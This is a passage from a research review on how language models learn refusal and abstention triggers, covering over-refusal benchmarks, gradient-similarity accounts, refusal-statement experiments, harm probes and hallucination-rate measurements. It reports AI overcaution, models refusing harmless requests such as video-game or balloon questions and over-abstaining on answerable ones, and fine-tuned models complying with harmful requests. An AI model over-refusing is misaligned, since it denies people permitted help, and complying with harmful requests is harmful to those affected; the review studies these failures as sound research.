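Much of the evidence so far would look the same whether a model had inferred a reason or had only learned which things go together. Wang and colleagues found that a constant steering vector can reproduce many cases of out-of-context reasoning. Wu and colleagues got 30 to 60 percent of their effect by adding a single direction to the hidden states of an untrained model. But a model could still have inferred a reason and stored its conclusion as a push toward a concept. Some associations are also more complex. Hahm and colleagues could bring out the second behavior by steering a model toward the first, even after removing the part of the vector that pointed toward the second.

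Imran and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could explain how their model recognized Pangolin. In one, the model first infers a description of the behavior from the examples and then recalls which chatbot fits it. In the other, training has given the name and the description similar internal representations, so examples of the behavior activate both. They suggest questions that the model could answer only through the first mechanism, such as which chatbot would *not* have given these answers, or whether the assistant is named after an amphibian. They didn't test these questions.

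The cheese experiment also allows both readings. The documents described an assistant that likes cream cheese and affordable things, and training on the first preference may have brought out the second, as it would have for Ducky. But the preferences extended to specific items in art and transport that the researchers had held out of training, which favors inference. To choose the cheaper of two unfamiliar items, a model must at least apply the concept of affordability to them.

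The two readings disagree most about the learned trigger when the reason behind the examples no longer applies. The misconduct tests don't help much here because they count harmful acts, which a model could avoid through general caution. Better tests would be to ask the model what triggers its behavior and to change the facts behind the examples. If a prompt states that Brie now costs less than cream cheese, a model that learned the preference because of affordability should choose Brie. A model that merely associates cream cheese with affordable things could keep choosing cream cheese.

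## Refusals: does the learned boundary follow harm or wording?

The three views make the most clearly different predictions about harmless requests in alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon, and harmful requests in calm words, such as how to keep collecting a late aunt's pension. A model that refuses because of alarming wording will refuse the first kind and answer the second. If training has made the model's overall character more cautious, it should refuse more of both kinds, and probably some requests that are neither harmful nor alarming. A model that has inferred that refusals exist to prevent harm should help with the balloon and refuse to help with the pension.

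Researchers have tested alarming but harmless requests much more than calmly worded harmful ones. They call the refusal of a harmless request *over-refusal*.

### How much models over-refuse

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) hand-wrote 250 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. The prompts fall into ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, and violence in video games. Meta's Llama 2, with its default system prompt, refused 38 percent of them outright and partly refused another 22 percent. It refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed a violent act in a safe context. One of these asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. The model evidently recognized that the question was about a game, but still declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life".

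Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words. That explanation fits Llama 2 better than GPT-4, which refused only 6 percent of the prompts outright. Most of GPT-4's refusals were to requests for private details about fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, so the subject of privacy probably mattered more than any violent word.

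XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts that form contrast pairs with the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The alarming word usually stays, so the test can detect a model that refuses because of wording alone. But XSTest has hardly any harmful requests in calm words, so it would miss a model that refuses only when a request is both harmful and alarmingly worded.

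OR-Bench, one of the tests that Xue and colleagues use, extends the idea to 80,000 automatically generated prompts. It includes a subset of harder prompts that strong models still tend to refuse and a set of toxic prompts to catch models that comply with everything.

Current commercial models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put prompts from ten public test suites to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and found the classic over-refusal suites "close to saturated". XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had years to correct the mistakes it measures, and a low refusal rate may mean only that a model has learned to handle that kind of prompt. The boundary is also slightly unstable. Of about 7,000 harmless or merely controversial prompts,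 each model refused between 9 and 144 on some attempts and answered them on others.

Some refusals come from separate classifiers that providers run to block requests, rather than from the model itself. Jordan logged these blocks separately. They show how the product behaves, with little evidence of what the model learned.

Models very rarely refuse ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If these models were overcautious in general, they would probably have refused more, so their over-refusal seems to depend on something about the alarming prompts.

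Whether a model refuses may depend on what the answer would give the user. Jordan took 265 requests that models had refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time, so the topic alone had not caused most of the refusals, as the third view would predict. But rewriting a request for instructions also changes its wording, so the result doesn't rule out a cue such as "write a script".

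Refusing more doesn't necessarily make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models, most of them several generations old. On OR-Bench, over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts) ranged from 0.04 to 40.7 percent and had almost no correlation with how often a model gave harmful answers (r = −0.03). Airavata, the model with the highest over-refusal, still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of the toxic prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1 percent on both measures. The correlation compares different models, so refusals of harmless and harmful prompts can still rise together within one model as safety training continues.

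The audit also has some evidence about harmful prompts that avoid explicit language. One of its benchmarks, ToxiGen, contains both implicit and explicit attacks on social groups, and all but three of the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1 percent of ToxiGen's toxic prompts. A model that reacted only to explicit language would probably have done worse. But Al Hasan and Biswas don't report results for implicit attacks separately, and their two judge models often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

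### Removing the harm from refused requests

Benchmarks can measure over-refusal without showing its source, so Xue and colleagues looked for the source in the training data. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request from a refusal dataset and had it remove the harmful intent while keeping everything else. The filing cabinet question mentioned earlier, for instance, began as a request for steps to break in and steal documents. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. They call these harmless rewrites "refusal triggers", although in this report's terms the rewrites contain incidental cues.

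They then had GPT-4o rewrite each remainder at three levels of paraphrase. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every object and action. Level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. At level 3, the filing cabinet request became "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment".

The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests that a Llama 3 model refused. The last column is for a model also trained on ordinary answers, with a weight of 0.2 on refusals and 0.8 on the rest.

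| Test request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The last column is more informative than the one for refusals alone, because a model that refused every request would also produce those refusals. Changing the wording at level 1 made almost no difference, so the model wasn't responding to exact phrases. Refusals became rarer only when the request lost some of its content, so the cue was closer to a situation, such as getting documents out of an office, than to a word. A Llama 2 model showed the same pattern, with refusals falling from 67 percent to 32 percent at level 3. Besides harm or wording, a model can therefore respond to a subject or an event that often accompanies harm.

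Hidden states gave similar evidence. In a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals, the researchers compared the hidden states of the harmless remainders with those of everyday questions from Koala, a dialogue collection. The questions the model refused were closer to the remainders than the questions it answered were.

#### Matched examples against generic ones

If harmless content has become a cue for refusal, training the model to answer requests with that content should weaken the cue. Xue and colleagues trained on refusals together with one of two sets of harmless examples: about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, or 248 based on the harmless remainders. They started with an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which already complied with most harmful requests. Results are given as percentages.

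| Test | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday questions (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused: grade-school math | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused: harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refused: OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Complied: harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples did much better with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model trained on them complied with 8 percent of the harmful requests instead of 1.4 percent. On two other benchmarks of harmful requests, compliance rose from zero to 2 or 3 percent.

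The results in this table don't support the paper's further claim that the method brings refusals below their level before training. With this method, refusals of everyday questions were four times as common as before training, and refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts were more than three times as common. Only two results fell below the starting level, and both came from other training methods.

The scoring was also crude. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". An answer that apologized and then helped would count as a refusal, and an answer that explained why robbery is wrong without using any of the listed phrases would count as compliance with a harmful request.

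The math result is hard to explain by resemblance to harmful requests. A model that refuses 96 percent of grade-school math problems has learned something close to "always refuse", even though its training included 22,000 ordinary answers. A similar mixture had a much milder effect in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, where a Llama 3 model trained on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals refused 41 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 99.9 percent here. Part of the advantage of the matched examples may therefore be that they kept the model from refusing almost everything, which better-balanced training might also have done.

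Closely matched examples worked best. When the researchers trained on level 2 paraphrases instead of the original remainders, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21 to 55 percent, almost as high as with Alpaca. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 8 to 3.5 percent. Surprisingly, dropping one detail from a training request had a large effect on refusals of unrelated everyday questions, and the researchers don't explain why.

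### Why refusal spreads to similar requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* offers a mathematical account of how refusal spreads. A training step on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for other prompts, so it changes the answers to those as well. When a model trains on prompt x with target answer y, the effect on another prompt x′ is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

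Here π is the model's probability for an answer, and η is the learning rate, or step size. G measures how far the model's output scores for x are from the target, and A converts a change in scores into a change in log-probability. K, the *similarity kernel*, is the product of the gradients of the two prompts' output scores, where a gradient lists how much each weight affects a score. K is large when the same weights affect the answers to both prompts. The formula applies to the first token of an answer, which largely determines whether the answer is a refusal.

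Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −4 for three questions, or a 2 percent chance each. Training on refusals raises the log-odds for the house question by 6, which brings its chance of refusal to 88 percent. If the balloon question has a similarity of 0.6 to the house question, its log-odds rise by 3.6 and its chance of refusal becomes 40 percent. If the question about baking bread has a similarity of 0.1, its chance rises to only 3 percent.

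The same arithmetic applies when training reduces refusals. If training on a helpful answer to the balloon question lowers its log-odds of refusal by 2, its chance of refusal drops from 40 to 8 percent. The house question's log-odds also fall, by 1.2, and its chance of refusal drops from 88 to 69 percent. Further training on both questions can still separate them, but it takes more training the more similar they are. The effect of training on one question on refusals of the other would explain why the matched examples reduced over-refusal so efficiently and also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

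The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful prompts and 25 alarming but harmless prompts from XSTest, along with 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful and the alarming prompts started and stayed high throughout safety training, and the refusal rates for the two groups rose together.

In one measurement, the alarming prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other. On this account, training on ordinary answers should help considerably with the alarming prompts, but it often doesn't help enough. The researchers suspect a flaw left over from pretraining but leave the question open.

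They tested the account by adding a stage before safety training that trained the model to give harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones more distinct hidden states at a middle layer. This lowered K between the two groups, and refusal spread less to the harmless prompts after ordinary safety training. Compliance with the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 34 to 71 percent for a Qwen model and from 59 to 85 percent for a Llama model, while the share of safe answers to harmful prompts fell by only one or two points. The extra stage used all of XSTest's harmless prompts, so the method's high XSTest scores aren't a fair test, but OR-Bench was new to the models. Adding the same XSTest prompts to the ordinary training data helped less on OR-Bench for the Qwen model and not at all for the Llama model.

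Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, asked why models over-refuse even when their training data includes correct answers to alarming questions. For such a question, let g_refuse be the gradient of the loss for a refusal and g_help the gradient for the correct answer, and let ḡ be the average gradient from harmful examples. After a small step on the harmful examples, the model's preference for refusing the harmless question changes by about

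η × (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ.

If ḡ resembles g_refuse more than g_help, the preference rises. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a Llama 2 model. The gradients from harmful examples were also very similar to one another, so their effects added up. Those from harmless examples varied more in direction, so a hundred correct answers can have less combined effect than a hundred refusals.

They then removed the part of the correct answers' gradients that lay along the main directions of the refusal gradients. The Llama 2 model then complied with 72 percent of hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 66 percent with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Separating the hidden states as well raised compliance to 77 percent. These gains are modest, so interference between gradients probably explains only part of the problem. The models in this experiment were also old.

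The kernel account doesn't favor any of the three views. K measures which prompts a model treats alike during training, but not why. XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts share words, grammar and often a subject, and any of these could produce a high K. Comparing a harmful request in alarming words with a harmful one in calm words would be more revealing. If K were low for that pair, safety training on alarmingly worded requests would do little to make the model refuse calmly worded harmful ones.

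### The refusal sentence and its reasons

Chen and colleagues suggest that refusals may have such similar gradients because they are repetitive. Many begin with nearly the same apology. Kim and Kim tested how much this apology contributes to over-refusal. They divided each refusal in their safety data into a *refusal statement*, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a *rationale*, which explains what is wrong with the request. They then trained models on the same requests paired with the statement, the rationale or both.

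The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless prompts come from XSTest and a similar benchmark, OKTest. The harmful ones come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. Partial refusals of harmless prompts count as refusals.

| Training answers | Complied, harmless (XSTest / OKTest) | Complied, harmful (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
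| Statement only | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
| Rationale naming the requested act | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |

Training on rationales alone, without the statement, made the model much more helpful with harmless prompts and slightly less safe on one benchmark of harmful prompts. On four benchmarks of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), it did about as well as the model trained on both the statement and the rationales. Rationales helped most when they named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior".

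This partly fits the third view, since the model does better with reasons that are specific enough to generalize from. But the model trained on both the refusal statement and the reasons complied with the fewest harmless prompts. Moving the refusal statement from the beginning of the answer to the end raised compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 39 to 60 percent. The reasons evidently help less when a stock sentence comes before them.

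A fixed opening sentence can make a model refuse more harmless requests even if the sentence isn't itself a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 71 to 44 percent. With 15 different refusal statements instead of one, compliance was 55 percent. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and the model may associate it with whatever the training requests have in common. Once the model produces that opening, it is likely to continue with a refusal.

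Another experiment tested whether the refusal statement becomes attached to particular words. The researchers trained five versions of the model, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version's training data, only answers to requests containing the chosen word began with a refusal statement. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88 to 72 percent. Compliance with questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" barely changed. The first view predicts this pattern. The result for "money" is weaker. Compliance with harmless money questions fell from 60 to 36 percent when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42 percent in each of the other four versions, a difference of three out of 50 test questions.

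### Training on both sides of the boundary

Developers often want a model to answer some requests about a subject and refuse others. A civics tutor, for instance, might have to answer questions about an election but refuse to write propaganda about it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to make this kind of distinction.

The first training set contained only refusals of harmful political prompts. After training, the model refused 85 percent of such prompts, up from 9 percent. The training also affected subjects it didn't cover. On three general safety benchmarks, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26 to 0.1 percent. But the model also refused 74 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2 percent.

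After training, the model refused requests that weren't political, as the second view would predict, but it also refused many that weren't harmful. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the improvement in safety from the increase in over-refusal. A model that had inferred a general aim of preventing harm would have improved on the safety benchmarks without refusing three quarters of XSTest.

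They then added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each made to pair with a harmful one on the same specific topic. For example, they paired a question about the Australian Border Force's part in a refugee policy with a request to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. They tested the model on 1,539 pairs not used in its training.

| Test prompts | Refused without harmless partners | Refused with harmless partners |
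|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage the 64 additional answers could do.

The improvement was limited to the subject the pairs covered. In a further comparison with a different training mix, adding harmless partners cut over-refusal on the political pairs from 53 to 5 percent but left XSTest refusals at 13 percent. A distilled DeepSeek model also improved greatly on the pairs but not on XSTest. A model can therefore learn a much better boundary in one subject and still respond to alarming words elsewhere. Adding general harmless prompts with helpful answers did reduce XSTest refusals, as did adding harmless prompts that looked dangerous, many of which were of the same types as XSTest's own.

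It is also unclear what the model learned from the political pairs. In both of the paper's example pairs, the harmless prompt is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful one is an instruction to argue for something. If that is typical, a model could do well on the pairs by answering questions and refusing instructions to persuade. This would be a better cue than political vocabulary, but it would still fail on a loaded question or a harmless request to write a debate speech.

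The answers paired with the harmless prompts mattered too. In a separate comparison using general prompts, replacing another model's answers with Qwen3-8B's own lowered XSTest refusals from 15 to 5 percent. The two sets of prompts were almost identical, but the researchers had also checked the new answers for refusals, so the change of author may not be the only cause of the drop.

### Do models still recognize harm when refusal fails?

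A model that refuses the wrong requests may be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may represent the difference internally but not use it properly when deciding whether to refuse. Refusal rates can't distinguish these possibilities. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined models that had begun to refuse too little after harmless fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples it started its answer with "Plan the heist". After the same amount of training on math problems instead, it still refused.

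The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in eight chat models. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. They read the hidden states at the last token of the request and the last token before the answer begins.

For each place they calculated

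retention = d′ after fine-tuning / d′ before fine-tuning,

where d′ is the difference between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If d′ falls from 4 to 1.5, for example, retention is about 0.38.

Retention was close to 1 at the end of the request in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, it was typically 0.87 in models that still refused and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. Retention at this later point was lower in models whose compliance with harmful requests had increased more (rank correlation −0.87). So the fine-tuned models still had information about harm after reading the request, but less of it remained in the same form just before the answer.

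Cao and colleagues also used the probes to study over-refusal, testing them on the original models with the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but look harmful. The probes classified 47 to 83 percent of these prompts as harmful just before the answer, but only 1 to 6 percent at the end of the request. The state just before the answer seems to reflect whether the model is inclined to refuse, while the earlier state is closer to what the request asks for. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a Llama 2 model, where harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones were visibly distinct at a middle layer and overlapped more in later layers.

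Together, these findings suggest that models often have a concept of harm that is only weakly connected to refusal. That would help explain why training on a few hundred examples, or removing one stock sentence, can change refusals so much. Training may only have to change how the model uses this existing concept.

The evidence for this is weaker than the near-perfect probe scores make it look. Harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the probes could partly rely on differences in style. The probes at the end of the request recognized only 27 to 51 percent of harmful requests from new sources, so their low error rate on OR-Bench came partly from rarely classifying anything as harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* also reports that classifiers working from internal features still don't reliably separate harmful prompts from alarming but harmless ones. A probe can also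 find information that the model never uses. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change just before the answer causes the weaker refusals. Testing that would require changing the hidden state at that point and seeing whether refusals return.

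## Caveats and admissions of ignorance: can a model learn a trigger that lies in its own knowledge?

The intended trigger for "I don't know" is the model's own lack of knowledge, whereas harm is found in the request. To learn when to use *abstention* (declining to give a definite answer), a model therefore has to respond to some sign of what it knows.

### Data built from another model's errors

Suppose developers put 2,000 questions to model A, which answers half of them correctly. They write training examples that give the right answer to those 1,000 questions and "I don't know" to the other 1,000. These examples exactly match what A knows. They then train model B on the same examples. B knows the answers to 300 of the questions A got wrong, but doesn't know the answers to 200 that A got right. Thirty percent of the "I don't know" examples therefore teach B to say it doesn't know answers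 that it does know.

Suppose also that 850 of the "I don't know" questions and 150 of the other questions look obscure because they ask about minor people or places. The table shows how many of the 2,000 examples each rule would fit.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when you don't know | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Say "I don't know" when the question looks obscure | 1,700 | 1,700 |

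For B, the rule about obscurity fits better than the intended one, so more data of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong rule. Even A might learn something close to the obscurity rule, which fits 85 percent of the examples and could be easier to learn. Developers can at least avoid the mismatch by testing the model they are about to train, as *R-Tuning* did in 2023.

### What a model learns from questions it can't answer

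In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters which questions are labeled "I don't know". They sampled 12 answers to each question in a trivia dataset from Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, and used the number of wrong answers to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question. The second was trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and on correct answers for the rest. The third was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for questions chosen at random.

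As test questions became less familiar, the copy trained only on correct answers made more mistakes, while the copy trained with well-placed labels answered "I don't know" more often. The copy trained with random labels gave that answer equally often, regardless of how familiar the questions were.

Kang and colleagues explain this by what a model can gain from examples it can't get right. It has no way to predict each answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the targets for unfamiliar questions have in common. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" for all of them,

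P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target for example i and L is the loss. In a multiple-choice experiment, half the unfamiliar questions had the target B and half had C. Splitting the probability evenly between B and C gives an average loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, while spreading it over all four options gives about 1.39. The fine-tuned model did shift toward B and C as the test questions became less familiar.

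In reinforcement learning, the reward determines the blind guess. The researchers gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also cost 3, the model learned to guess, since guessing could never do worse. When abstaining cost nothing, it learned to abstain. A random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, and answering pays only if the probability p of being right satisfies

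2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.6.

So the reward also sets how sure a model should be before it answers, without anyone stating the threshold.

These experiments don't quite establish that the model was responding to its own knowledge. The questions Llama 2 didn't know the answers to probably tended to look obscure, and the test questions came from the same source, so a model that had learned to react to how obscure a question looked could have produced much the same results.

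#### Training on unfamiliar facts

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also teach a model to guess, even if nobody intended it to teach anything about ignorance. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on question-and-answer pairs and varied the share of facts that the model didn't already know. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on other questions. They fitted the test accuracy, in percent, with

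accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had fitted so far, and u is the same for unknown facts. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. When the model has fitted 90 percent of the known facts and 10 percent of the unknown ones, the formula gives 39.8 percent. Fitting everything lowers this to 36.4.

The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. After long training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on the best-known test questions was 55.8 percent, compared with 95.6 percent when training stopped early. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), reports that learning new facts made the new answers more probable even in unrelated contexts. That looks more like interference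 between facts than a learned policy of guessing, though both may contribute.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that knowledge comes in degrees. Asked for the capital of the Toledo District in Belize, their model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes said Belmopan, depending on the examples in the prompt. Anyone who builds abstention data has to decide whether such a question counts as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) counts a question as known only if the model's confidence reaches a chosen threshold, 1.0 by default, so any doubt turns the question into an "I don't know" example. A model trained on such data may say "I don't know" to many questions it would usually get right. That may suit some uses, since a doctor and a quiz contestant would want different thresholds, but the examples don't state which threshold the developers chose.

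### Over-abstention after training

To evaluate a trained model, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before training, and as unknown otherwise. After good training, the model should stay accurate on the known questions and abstain on the unknown ones. This is a sensible way to measure the learned trigger, although a lucky guess before training will count as knowledge.

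*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer with the help of retrieved documents and are asked to abstain only if neither the documents nor their own knowledge supplies the answer. Fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models with a method called Trust-Align made them abstain correctly more often, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 49.1 to 22.7 percent for the smaller model and from 57.9 to 24.5 percent for the larger.

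The smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions. Its starting model had answered 43.2 percent of these correctly, not much below its overall accuracy of 49.1 percent. If the trained model had been abstaining on questions it didn't know the answers to, the starting model should have got almost all of them wrong. The larger model's 401 abstentions show the same pattern. Its starting model had answered 52.4 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 57.9 percent overall.

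Trust-Align trains a model to abstain whenever the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, so the model probably learned that trigger. The trigger is easy to teach because it lies in the prompt, and it doesn't depend on what the model knows.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward that, on unanswerable questions, gives credit both for abstaining and for identifying the missing information. A model that disclaims everything obscure can't earn the credit for identifying what is missing, which should make the reward harder to satisfy with a crude cue. In *DeclineCraft*'s tests, Abstain-R1's accuracy fell from 49.1 to 44.9 percent, a much smaller loss than the Trust-Align models had. But it too gave up some correct answers for more abstention, and its training questions lacked information that anyone would need, which a model can detect from the text.

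Researchers disagree about whether abstention carries over to new subjects. *R-Tuning* describes it as a task-independent "meta-skill" that improves with training on several tasks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews evidence that abstention training generalized poorly across subjects and that fine-tuning sometimes weakened an existing ability to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests, with 20 models and 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. We would expect this decline from Kang and colleagues' reward experiment if training on checkable problems gives no credit for abstaining. But many of the benchmark's questions have false premises or leave out necessary details,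 so a low score can mean that a model missed a flaw in the question rather than a gap in its knowledge.

### Internal signals of not knowing

A model that fails to abstain may still have an internal sign that it should, just as Cao and colleagues found information about harm in models that had stopped refusing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, yet the models often failed to point out when it wasn't. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses such internal evidence to build training data, in the hope of reducing both over-abstention and made-up answers.

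Researchers often look for these signals with a *difference in means*. They record hidden states for prompts that call for abstention and for prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average(h | should abstain) − average(h | should answer)

They can then test whether v affects behavior by using it as a steering vector. The method has the same weakness as the training data, because if the "should abstain" prompts all concern obscure people, v may represent obscurity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the reason for abstaining, and treats ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety separately. It also describes earlier work that found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between proper refusals and over-refusal.

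*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the separation by asking Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. When the researchers added a safety-refusal direction, the model replied, "I can't provide information on that." When they added an abstention direction instead, it replied that there was no record of any such person.

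Neither reply is "I don't know", and the second is a false denial, like the rejections of real inventions that Tülu 3 learned from its training data. The researchers looked for abstention in questions with missing evidence, unsolvable problems and false premises, which may be why the model challenged the question. So a direction can control abstention without representing the limits of a model's knowledge.

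On the whole, this evidence fits the first view best, provided that a cue can be in a model's hidden states as well as in the prompt. Models associate "I don't know" with whatever accompanied it in training, which may be unfamiliarity, obscurity or a missing document. If they had inferred why people admit ignorance, they should do so more reliably on new subjects than they seem to. The second view probably explains part of the over-abstention, since Wu and colleagues made models say "I don't know" more often just by training them on the reactions of someone who feels incapable.

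### How often leading models guess

Commercial models now differ enormously in how readily they admit ignorance. The best-known measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A grading model sorts the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

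i / (p + i + a),

the share of incorrect answers among all questions that the model didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its rate is 50 percent, although only a quarter of its attempted answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The table combines October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, partly using the test's net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones).

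| Model (reasoning effort) | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Fable guesses on a larger share of the questions it can't answer than Opus, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it can answer more questions correctly. The Gemini models can answer fewer questions correctly than either, but they are wrong far less often. Evidently, a developer can train a leading model to abstain most of the time when it would otherwise be wrong. AbstentionBench's results from mid-2025 gave little reason to expect this.

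It is harder to tell how much this lowers accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) put Argon's accuracy five points below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Argon may have responded "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly. But 3.1 Pro may also have gained those points from lucky guesses, which count as correct answers and are excluded from the hallucination rate.

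Argon's rate in September was 15 percent, not 4. Between the two measurements, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. So the rate depends on the questions as well as the model, and figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. Reasoning effort matters too, since Carbon's rate was only 4 percent at medium effort. One comparison proves little, but it agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about reasoning.

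For the question of triggers, the main limitation is that the test's instructions tell the model to admit when it doesn't know, and add that this is better than giving a wrong answer. The rate therefore measures how well a model applies a trigger stated in the prompt. A model could do well on this test and still guess freely when a user asks a question without those instructions.

### Medical disclaimers

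A model might add a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" whenever a question contains medical words, whenever a wrong answer could hurt someone, or whenever it is unsure of the answer. The first two triggers can occur separately. "When did ibuprofen first go on sale?" contains a medical word but carries almost no risk. "My father's smile has gone crooked and he can't lift his left arm" contains no medical terms but describes signs of a stroke.

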